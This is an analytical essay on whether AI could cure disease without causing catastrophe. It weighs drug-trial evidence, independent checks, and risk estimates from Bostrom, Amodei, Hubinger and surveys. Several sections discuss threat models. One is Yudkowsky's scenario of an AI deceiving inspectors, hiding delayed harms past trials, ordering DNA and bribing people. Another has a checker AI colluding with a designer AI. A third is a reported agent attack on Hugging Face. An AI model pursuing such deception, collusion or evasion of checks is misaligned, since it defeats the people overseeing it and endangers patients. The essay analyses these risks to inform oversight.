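| Research assistant under direction | Faster early development and fewer wasted experiments | Drug companies' own reports; a disputed enzyme discovery | Scientific papers, company data and software; people place the orders |
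| Autonomous research organisation | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Arguments about talent and speed, but no drug | Laboratories, suppliers, the internet, a budget and staff who follow its instructions |

Most of the evidence for AI that assists research comes from companies describing their own work, and they don't always say which kind of system they used. Novo Nordisk told Reuters that AI had cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. If the rounds follow one another, this stage now takes 12 weeks instead of about 64, which saves only about a year of the 10 to 15 that drug development usually takes. Sanofi says it saved at least a year on an asthma drug because an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-finding study.

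Outsiders find it hard to tell how much an AI assistant contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since an assistant may add something valuable to work that people have nearly finished. But if the group is right, the case is poor evidence that AI can do biology without experts to guide it. To settle how much Claude contributed, outsiders would need a record of what the scientists gave it and what it produced. The discovery is also still far from a treatment for patients.

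There is no comparable evidence for an autonomous research organisation. Anthropic has opened its own laboratory, which may produce some. Aliza Apple, who runs a programme at Eli Lilly that shares AI models with smaller companies, thinks claims about curing all disease overstate what the technology can do now. She says it would be "great for them to cure one" before anybody discusses the rest.

The access column matters most for safety. A narrow model that predicts toxicity is still dual use, and somebody could steal it and use it to search for poisons, but it can't hire a supplier or copy itself to another company's servers. A research assistant needs more watching, though the people running it can deny it access to suppliers and money and still get most of its value. An autonomous research organisation needs the permissions that defenders of control would like to grant slowly, because without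 them it could only work as an assistant.

Laboratories may move gradually from one arrangement to the other. Bristol Myers Squibb already wants to connect its models to automated laboratory equipment so it can make better molecules faster. At the cancer laboratory, the staff might first let their assistant reorder common reagents, then choose the next experiment, then work through the weekend. Each step would save time, and the laboratory could become an autonomous research organisation without anyone deciding to build one.

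Companies also want powerful AI to write software and automate other work, so they would keep building it even if medicine could manage without it. The risk would therefore remain, although Javorsky's argument removes one excuse for taking it.

### Single diseases and ageing

Some diseases seem to require much more intelligence to cure than others. Cystic fibrosis and sickle cell anaemia each come from a single molecular fault, so they suit tools that work on molecules. Heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and most cancers involve many parts of the body at once. Doctors already cure most testicular cancers and most childhood leukaemias, so Javorsky's claim that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease is too strong for cancer. They learned to do this through decades of trials, one type of cancer at a time, and narrow AI models and research assistants could plausibly help them do the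 same for other cancers.

The evidence on ageing is much thinner. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that rentosertib came from a platform based on the biology of ageing and that the lung disease it treats is age-related. But the trial measured patients' breathing, and a drug can treat a disease of old age without slowing ageing, just as cataract surgery can restore sight without slowing ageing.

Tests of whether a treatment extends life are also very slow. Kimmel says that researchers have no practical way to measure the lifespans of large numbers of primates. If a 70-year-old took a drug today, it would take 80 years to find out whether she would reach 150, the lifespan Amodei forecasts. A trial of several thousand 80-year-olds might show within a few years whether a treatment prevented deaths, because roughly one in twenty people that age dies each year, but it would not show whether people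 could live to 150.

No one has lived to 150, so a narrow model has no data on such people to learn from. Anyone who expects AI to extend lives that far within a decade or two is relying on something close to an autonomous research organisation, a system that can work out what no dataset contains and then test its ideas on a large scale. People who hope for better cancer drugs can oppose superintelligence and still expect to see some of them. The charge of inconsistency has more force against people who expect a cure for ageing, because they will probably have to depend on alignment and control.

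## Whether a proposed cure can be checked without trusting the AI

Drug testing might offer a safeguard that doesn't depend on trusting the AI. Before doctors can prescribe a new drug, its maker has to test it in the laboratory, in animals and in people, and then persuade a regulator that it works and is safe enough to use. A drug from a hostile AI would face the same tests as one from a human chemist, so if the tests are good enough, people can judge the drug without knowing the AI's goals.

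### One drug, from the dish to the regulator

Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, has nearly completed this process. It is only loosely an AI drug, but a regulator would ask for the same kinds of evidence about a molecule an AI invented by itself.

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive the inflammation in psoriasis. Three related enzymes, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, have many other functions in the body, and several drugs that block them carry official warnings about heart attacks, blood clots and cancer. According to Takeda, zasocitinib was more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the other three in laboratory tests. But a test of what a molecule binds to can't show what happens to a person who takes a TYK2 blocker every day for twenty years.

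Researchers next test the drug in animals, at much higher doses than any patient would take. They look for organ damage and use the results to choose a cautious first dose for people. These studies catch many straightforward poisons, but a drug that is safe in rats can still harm people.

The first human trials are small and often enrol healthy volunteers. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that rentosertib was first tested in 78 people. These trials show how long a drug stays in the body and which side effects are common. A phase 2 trial of zasocitinib compared several doses in about 260 patients for 12 weeks, which is long enough to see whether skin clears but much too short to detect harm that develops slowly.

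Takeda's two main phase 3 trials had 693 and 1,108 participants in 21 countries. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew whether a patient was taking zasocitinib, the older pill apremilast or a placebo, so the result doesn't depend on who invented the drug. If zasocitinib did nothing, its patients would have done about as well as those on placebo, whatever a computer had predicted.

In a third study, about 2,100 people take the drug, some for up to three years, and all of them know they are taking it. There is no comparison group, so the researchers will struggle to tell whether the drug makes a common illness slightly more common. The FDA will review all of this and can inspect factories and trial records, but it can't review evidence that nobody has collected yet, such as data on the drug's effects after ten years.

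### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much harm a clean trial could have missed. Suppose that 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure. If the true chance of liver failure is *p* for each person, the chance of seeing no cases among all 3,000 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

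(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

In any large trial with no cases, the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of people who took the drug.

If none of the nearly 3,000 patients in Takeda's phase 3 programme suffered a particular harm, the trials could at best show that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 1,000. If ten million of the about 66 million people with psoriasis took a drug that caused liver failure at that rate, there would be 10,000 cases. The true number could well be zero, but the trials alone would not rule out 10,000. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, a company would have to give the drug to 300,000 people, which no company does before approval.

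The rule covers only harms that would appear during the trial, and only if nobody in the trial suffered them. Rofecoxib shows why both conditions matter. The FDA approved it in 1999, and Merck sold it as Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking rofecoxib as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen was protecting patients' hearts.

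The answer came from a trial of about 2,600 people that Merck had set up to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, this time comparing the drug with a placebo. Over roughly three years, 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo, and the gap became clear only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, by which time more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, a safety official at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

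In the bowel trial, there was about one extra case of this harm for every 65 people, some fifteen times the limit that the rule of three gives for 3,000 patients. Doctors still missed it at first because most people in the early trials took the drug for a short time, and because heart attacks are common enough that a few more don't stand out. Merck also had a strong interest in the innocent explanation.

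Even so, rofecoxib was a long way from a catastrophe. It harmed only people who took it, and they could stop.

### What Yudkowsky thinks nobody can check

Yudkowsky argues that people will not be able to check the outputs of a very powerful AI when it matters most. In his MIRI list of difficulties, he says a plan better than any human plan must use facts about the world that people don't know, so people can't predict all of its results. He argues that if people could follow everything an AI proposed in a field, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field. He adds that an AI that understood its situation could choose its outputs to deceive the people inspecting them.

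The strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim is about "pivotal" outputs, meaning those powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. A cancer drug is not pivotal in this sense, so people might still be able to check one even if he is right about pivotal outputs.

He compares the problem to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not understand why the air comes out cold but could feel the cold air once the machine was running. Doctors often rely on results in the same way. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. A trial can test a drug that nobody understands, as long as its harms appear while somebody is looking for them and before many people have taken it. How far an AI's treatment meets those conditions depends on the kind of treatment.

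A small molecule such as zasocitinib meets them fairly well. Chemists can make it themselves from its formula and confirm that the pill contains nothing else, so they don't have to trust the AI about what it is. The body usually clears it within days or weeks once a patient stops taking it. The main weakness is that harm can appear years later. From the 1940s until 1971, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages, and some of their daughters developed a rare cancer in their teens and twenties. A hostile AI that knew how long trials last might deliberately look for a molecule with such a delay. Calculations like the rule of three wouldn't protect against this, because they assume that harm occurs at a steady rate. The AI would still need to find a molecule that treated the disease, passed every other test and caused harm only after the trials ended.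 That is far beyond present systems, but Yudkowsky is talking about future ones.

Gene therapy is harder to check. Scientists can read its genetic sequence letter by letter, but some therapies insert themselves into a patient's own DNA, and the effect depends on where they land. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys born without working immune systems. Most gained one, but five later developed leukaemia because the treatment had switched on a gene that promotes cancer, and one of them died. Doctors could not withdraw the therapy because it was already part of the boys' cells. The FDA now recommends that developers of such therapies follow patients for up to 15 years.

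However, each gene therapy reaches relatively few people, and laboratories can test whether the virus that carries it can copy itself. An AI-designed therapy that failed this test would not reach patients. The check would not work at all for a treatment meant to spread, such as the self-spreading vaccines some researchers have proposed for wild animals, because nobody could confine it to the participants in a trial.

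A treatment for ageing would be the hardest to check, because its benefits, and possibly its harms, would take decades to appear. Researchers therefore look for faster ways to measure its effects. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) describes one attempt using six "ageing clocks", programs that estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood. The company applied them to samples from 42 patients in its 12-week trial, and all six gave a lower age for those who had taken the drug.

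The agreement between the six clocks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all six used data from the same few patients. The patients also had a serious lung disease, so the drug might have changed their blood by treating the disease rather than by slowing ageing. And a treatment can change a sign of ageing without changing ageing itself, as hair dye does. Cardiologists learned in the 1980s that improving a warning sign doesn't always help the patient. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them, until a trial found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

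Amodei sees this difficulty and writes that the field's most important need may be measures of ageing that are "non-Goodhart-able". He is referring to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. An AI that searched millions of molecules for the one that most lowered an ageing clock's reading would be optimising heavily for that measure.

According to *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper thinks language models are good at tasks where somebody can verify the answer, and that curing cancer involves many tasks where nobody can. If she is right, slow feedback would make it harder both to train an AI to find a cure and to check the cure it found.

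An ageing treatment could also have far more users than any other drug. If a billion healthy people took it, a harm that affected 1 in 1,000 would injure a million, and a delayed harm that affected most of them would be a catastrophe. Governments could offer the treatment to the very old first and widen access over several decades, so that any late effects appeared in a small group. That would be sensible, but most people now in middle age would be old or dead before their turn came.

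### What the AI does along the way

All these tests examine only the product. An AI could design an excellent drug while copying itself to somebody else's computers, and the tests would not detect it. In Yudkowsky's example of how an AI might kill everyone, it emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The microscopic machines he imagines this producing may be impossible to build, but an AI could order the ingredients of a virus in the same way, without any drug application that a regulator could reject.

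The attack on Hugging Face in July likewise happened while OpenAI's agents were working on a task, before anyone had reason to evaluate what they produced. How dangerous a medical AI is while it works depends on its access to laboratory equipment, suppliers and the internet, and only monitoring and restricting the work itself can address that danger. The FDA does not supervise the servers on which a company runs its AI.

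If chemists are going to test every compound anyway, the cancer laboratory loses less by not letting its AI order or make anything.

A good test of the product also needs people whom the AI can't influence. Somebody has to assign the patients to groups at random, keep the assignments secret, record what happens to each patient and analyse the results. People and simple software do most of this now. But companies want AI to speed up trials too, and Demsas lists reports that Novo Nordisk has used Claude to reduce trial paperwork. Drafting documents is fairly harmless, but if the same model also chose the patients and decided which illnesses counted as side effects, the trial would no longer be much of a check on it.

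Using a different AI as the checker may not solve this. Yudkowsky predicts that two AIs far more intelligent than today's could make a deal despite having different aims, with the checker approving a dangerous design in return for a share of what the designer gains. For current systems, Amodei's simpler worry about shared failures is reason enough to doubt that a different AI would be a reliable checker.

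### Faster trials

Amodei's forecast would also leave less time for the product check. He blames the slowness of trials partly on bureaucracy but more on the drugs, since most new ones barely work and it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit. He expects AI to produce much better drugs, and he thinks his timetable would allow about a year for each, from start to finish. He also hopes that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, will reduce the number of attempts needed in people, especially for ageing. By contrast, the lead investigator of rentosertib's phase 3 trial expects three to four years from the start of that trial to approval if things go well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

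The reply that large effects need smaller trials is correct as far as it goes. A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients needed in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n ≈ 16 × m(1 − m) / d²

Here *d* is the difference between the two success rates and *m* is their average. For zasocitinib and placebo, the rates were about 70% and 12%, and the formula gives about 12 patients in each group. If the drug had raised the rate only from 12% to 15%, Takeda would have needed about 2,100 in each. Because the difference is squared, testing a drug that works half as well takes roughly four times as many patients.

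Safety doesn't follow this formula. A trial with 12 people on zasocitinib would probably have proved that it clears skin, but it would have had about a 7% chance of missing a harm that affected one patient in five. A drug that works very well can still have a rare or late side effect. Rofecoxib, for example, relieved pain but raised the risk of heart attacks. Researchers need as many people and as many years to find such an effect as they would for a drug that barely works.

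Amodei's best example of speed is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. He says regulators approved them in nine months and arguably should have taken about two. But Pfizer's main trial was fast because around 44,000 volunteers joined quickly in the middle of an epidemic, and in this respect regulators had more evidence than usual. Even then, doctors discovered only after the vaccines were in wide use that they occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men.

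A reader commenting at Asimov Press suggests that nobody would need 15 years of studies if a miracle drug left every patient perfectly healthy by every available measure within a few months. This is surely right for someone with a fatal cancer, since avoiding death within a year is worth a small risk of leukaemia in ten years. But it is a poor argument for a drug that healthy 40-year-olds would take for the rest of their lives to slow ageing. They have decades in which to suffer a late harm, and they already look healthy by every available measure, so looking healthy a few months later would not show that the drug worked.

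In *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi predict that companies will ask to run shorter or smaller trials of AI-designed drugs, and sometimes to skip the traditional trial of whether a drug works. They think this is occasionally reasonable. For example, when a company makes a near copy of an existing biological medicine, laboratory analysis can often show that the two are so alike that a patient trial would add little. But they say no prediction can replace a trial for an Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tried in people.

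A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the risk of relying on a model that only its developer has tested. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic claimed an accuracy of 76% to 83%. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, University of Michigan researchers tested the tool on their own hospital's patients and found that it correctly ranked them by risk only 63% of the time; guessing would have achieved 50%.

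The tool flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis and missed 1,709, or two thirds, according to counts reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It also raised 6,128 false alarms. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objections that the researchers had not adjusted the tool to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. Both objections are relevant, but a hospital that switched the tool on without adjusting it would have had the same problems.

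The gap arose partly because the tool used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the tool's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the tool was no more accurate than a coin toss when it used only data from before any tests or treatment. A simulation of a drug trial could contain a similar flaw, and its developers might not find it by testing the simulation on more of the same data.

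Epic has since rebuilt the tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, which was about as well as Epic had claimed or better. But at a setting that caught 60% of cases, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. So independent testing works, and it helped expose the faults of the first version. However, that version had been in use for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025.

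Epstein and Niazi want regulators to state which uncertainty each required study is meant to resolve, and to accept a model in its place only if the model can resolve the same uncertainty. They also want developers to test these models against real patient outcomes, not just against other models. This seems the right standard, but it limits how much time models can save. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early studies, to design good drugs. A simulation good enough to replace a trial would presumably need even more. For ageing, patient outcomes are decades away. Amodei's virtual biologist would probably build the simulations as well as the drugs, so a regulator who accepted its simulation before those outcomes were known would be trusting the AI to check its own work.

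## How likely cures without catastrophe are

People who want to know what to expect from AI have much less evidence than a drug regulator can wait for, so they can only estimate chances. Cures without catastrophe would require AI to produce the cures and not cause a catastrophe. The chance of both depends partly on how the two are connected, which a few invented numbers can illustrate.

### Two chances and their overlap

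Suppose AI has a 60% chance of curing most disease and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Both could happen, since AI might cure cancer one year and help somebody start a pandemic a few years later.

If catastrophes happened only in futures that also had the cures, they would spoil 20 of the 60 percentage points and leave 40%. If they happened only in futures without the cures, the full 60% would remain. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the chance of cures without catastrophe would be:

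0.60 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.48

The same two forecasts are therefore compatible with any probability of cures without catastrophe from 40% to 60%. Even if cures are likely and catastrophe is unlikely, the chance of getting cures without catastrophe may still be below 50%.

### When both depend on capability

Cures and catastrophe probably do have something to do with each other, because greater capability makes both more likely. Suppose that AI is equally likely to turn out highly capable or much less so, with these chances (also invented):

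| | High capability | Low capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cures | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 35% | 5% |

The averages are still 60% and 20%. If cures and catastrophe are independent once the level of capability is known, the chance of cures without catastrophe is:

0.5 × (0.90 × 0.65) + 0.5 × (0.30 × 0.95) = 0.435

The chance of cures without catastrophe in this example is 43.5%, down from 48%. Someone who learned that the cures were certain should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 27.5%, because the news would be evidence of high capability. So a weak version of the charge of inconsistency is correct, since expecting cures should make people somewhat more worried about a catastrophe.

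If alignment and control cut the chance of catastrophe at high capability from 35% to 10%, the chance of cures without catastrophe rises to about 55%. If the safeguards work only on less capable AI, and cut its chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, the chance of cures without catastrophe is about 44%. Even perfect safeguards on less capable AI would leave it at about 44%, because there was so little risk to remove.

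Control therefore has to work on AI systems capable enough to produce the cures. Safeguards for systems like today's may be enough if the cures come from research assistants that scientists direct. But if they come from autonomous research organisations, a good safety record with assistants is only indirect evidence that control will work.

The main positions imply different numbers in the table. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance of catastrophe from highly capable AI at close to 100%. The overall chance of cures without catastrophe would then fall to about 14%, all of it from less capable AI. Javorsky would say that the 30% chance of less capable AI producing the cures is too low. If it were 60%, less capable AI would have a 57% chance of producing cures without catastrophe, almost as good as the 58.5% for highly capable AI and with one seventh of the risk. Amodei's position requires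 both a high chance that highly capable AI produces the cures and safeguards that work on it.

### Risk that continues after the cure

A single probability of catastrophe doesn't show how long the danger lasts. Companies won't switch off powerful AI once it has cured cancer, so people will have to keep it safe every year it runs. Small yearly risks add up, as do the risks from building one dangerous system after another. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one would be about 82% over ten years and 67% over twenty. Most people who ran this risk for a decade would come through unharmed, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had never been serious.

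The trend in yearly risk matters as much as its starting point. If the risk began at 2% and halved every year, the chance of getting through the decade would be about 96%. If it grew as AI became more capable, the chance would be below 82%. Much therefore depends on whether oversight is catching up with AI or falling behind, and the record so far doesn't show which.

### Bostrom's risky operation

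In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting, rather than how likely a catastrophe is. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person alive today has 40 more years to live. (Global life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

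Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Building it raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97%

The 97% depends on the figure of 1,400 years, which assumes a cure for ageing, the benefit for which the evidence is weakest. If AI cured many diseases but not ageing, so that people had 60 more years instead of 40, the same calculation would give a break-even risk of about 33%.

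Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p₀* be the risk at the start and *r* the continuous rate at which it falls. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m₁* the rate with it (1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest average life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. About 2.5% of the people waiting die during each year of delay, so delay is worthwhile only while safety research reduces the risk fast enough to make up for those deaths.

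If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is 32%. If it starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the best choice is to build at once. If it starts at 20% but halves every year, the best wait is about two and a half years, until the risk is around 3%. The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress.

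He adds several refinements:

- *Impatience.* People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the later centuries of a very long life count for less. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.
- *Caution.* Many people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. Someone who values the next few decades more than the later centuries should accept less risk.
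- *When to pause.* He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. For many settings, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely.
- *Tests.* If researchers can test how dangerous the system is, its developers should launch it sooner after good results and later after bad ones.
- *Who gains.* The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that puts the worst-off first would choose an earlier date.

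Javorsky's case would also be stronger if ordinary medicine or narrow AI found a good treatment for ageing, because people could then wait much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for safer AI.

He doesn't treat his results as a policy. A badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Computer hardware could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly afterwards.

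None of this supports the claim that control will keep powerful AI safe. Bostrom's formula takes the risk of catastrophe as an input, and he concludes that people might rationally accept a high risk, just as a patient can sensibly agree to an operation that kills half the people who have it. In the example that starts at 50%, people launch superintelligence when the chance that it kills everyone is almost one in three. Although the 97% figure is a reason for taking the gamble, it gives no reason to expect cures without catastrophe.

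### Häggström's objection

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation counts only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work helped make the welfare of people in the far future central to the debate about human extinction, so Häggström was shocked that he left them out. Bostrom openly acknowledges the omission and says that an analysis including future generations can come later. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom present a reckless conclusion without taking responsibility for it.

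He also objects that people care about more than their own health and lifespan. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from other readers. He says the interests of existing people are only one part of morality, but are worth studying separately. He also points out that governments already spend far more on their living citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. And he denies that his simplest model makes a 97% risk "acceptable", because the model shows only the risk at which average life expectancy breaks even.

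One critic proposed a different bargain: killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The simplest model gives this the same score as a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet almost everybody would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that choosing people by lottery and killing them may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that it would leave the survivors far better off than the victims. His point about killing is fair, but the two bargains also differ in whether anyone is left to carry on the human race, and a model that counts only existing people's years leaves that out.

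The results change a lot if people care even moderately about future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make human survival more likely could wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would then fall from 32% to about 16%. Häggström's objection therefore seriously weakens the case for hurrying, although it doesn't show that people should wait forever.

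### The odds that insiders give

Several people who expect enormous medical benefits from AI have also estimated the chance of disaster. In 2023 Amodei guessed that things would go really well but put the risk of their going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to Fortune (2023). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he later gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well".

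The later pair of numbers adds up to 100%, leaving no room for outcomes in between. If "really, really well" includes the cures, Amodei was putting the chance of cures without catastrophe at about 75%, and treating the cures as nearly certain if no catastrophe happened. That is much more confidence than the evidence on drug development justifies. But he was answering a question on stage and probably didn't mean the figures so literally.

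Amodei has since stopped giving a single figure. In September 2026 he told CNN that the chance of disaster is very low if companies and governments take the right path, and higher if they take the wrong one, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. This is a better way to describe a risk that people can change, but the overall risk still depends on how likely they are to take the right path. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. If both paths are equally likely, the overall risk is 21%. For it to be 10%, the chance of taking the right path would have to be almost 80%, and Amodei's own account of competition between companies and countries gives reason to doubt that it is that high.

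Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*, a Turkish report of an interview Amodei gave to CBS, says that he believes the benefits of AI outweigh its serious risks. Like Bostrom's argument, this judgement about whether the technology is worth having could be right even if the risk were high.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a more specific warning that month. After a colleague resigned over the dangers of AI, he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes him as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He wasn't speaking for the company, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that he later said the risk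 from current models is low. His two statements are consistent if the danger comes from much more capable systems, which Amodei also expects to produce the cures.

Hubinger's figure is not directly comparable with Amodei's, because Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while Amodei's "really, really badly" has no deadline and could include disasters that most people survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The estimates it lists range from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

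### What surveys add

Surveys include more than the opinions of a few famous people. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median estimate was 5%. The mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave very high figures.

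About 68% of respondents thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. It is therefore common in the field to expect both great benefits and serious danger, though critics question whether the two views are consistent.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Other participants who were asked about extinction or a similar loss of power, with no time limit, again gave a median answer of 5%. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the wording must have affected the answers.

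In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. They had months to argue with one another, but their estimates barely converged. The superforecasters are good at questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The experts know more about AI, but people who think AI is especially powerful may be more likely to enter the field.

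These surveys are evidence that the risk is worth taking seriously. They don't establish whether it is nearer 1% or 20%, and the difference would matter a great deal to any decision about how fast to develop AI. They also covered catastrophe separately from medical progress, so they don't give the chance of cures without catastrophe.

### How hope and dread affect the estimates

People's opinions of a technology's benefits also tend to influence their opinions of its risks. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and her colleagues asked students to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students then read a short passage about one of these technologies and rated it again. Each passage made either the benefits or the risks seem high or low, without mentioning the other.

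On the whole, students who read that a technology had great benefits came to see it as less risky, and those who read that it was dangerous came to see it as less useful. In another experiment, people who had to answer quickly tended more strongly to rate risky things as useless and useful things as safe. Finucane and colleagues concluded that people judge both risk and benefit partly by whether they have a good or bad feeling about the technology in general.

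Some of this could be sensible, since a student who reads that nuclear power is very useful might infer that engineers have worked harder to make it safe. The effect of time pressure is harder to explain that way, because having less time to think doesn't give anyone new information. The experiments didn't involve AI, so they don't show how strong the effect would be for it.

If the effect does apply to AI, people with a generally good feeling about AI will raise their estimate of the chance of cures and lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. That is a mistake, because the two chances rise together in the table of high and low capability.

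Someone who has lost a parent to cancer might read a forecast of cures, feel more warmly towards AI, and begin to think it safer. The argument that AI can be controlled then gives them a respectable reason to believe what they already wanted to believe. They may accept that safeguards will work on very capable AI without asking for evidence, because otherwise they would have to accept that the AI they hope will cure disease is also dangerous.

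Dread can distort judgement in the opposite direction. Paul Slovic, one of Finucane's co-authors, had found that people are especially afraid of hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. An AI catastrophe closely fits that description. Someone who has just read about agents attacking Hugging Face may dismiss good safeguards as useless. They may also accept Javorsky's doubts about medical AI too quickly, because a frightening technology is easier to reject if it wouldn't have cured anyone.

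People on both sides also question each other's motives, and critics have accused people at Anthropic both of exaggerating the danger and of playing it down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's warning, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Häggström suspected, before Amodei called for a slowdown, that Amodei had persuaded himself it was right to press on, driven more by glory and ambition than by money.

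Neither accusation shows that anyone is wrong. A motive is a good reason to check a claim more carefully and to prefer evidence from people who don't share the motive, but the claim can still be true. A drug company wants its drug to work, for example, and sometimes the drug does work. If Anthropic says its safeguards work, outsiders have to test them. If Hubinger says nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, anyone who disagrees can respond by presenting one.

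Readers can also check their judgement by imagining that a company wants to run millions of highly capable agents to design advertising, with the same permissions and safeguards as agents working to cure cancer. Someone who would find the evidence of safety inadequate for that company should find it inadequate for a cancer laboratory too, because the agents' purpose doesn't make them safer. They may still think that curing cancer justifies a larger risk.
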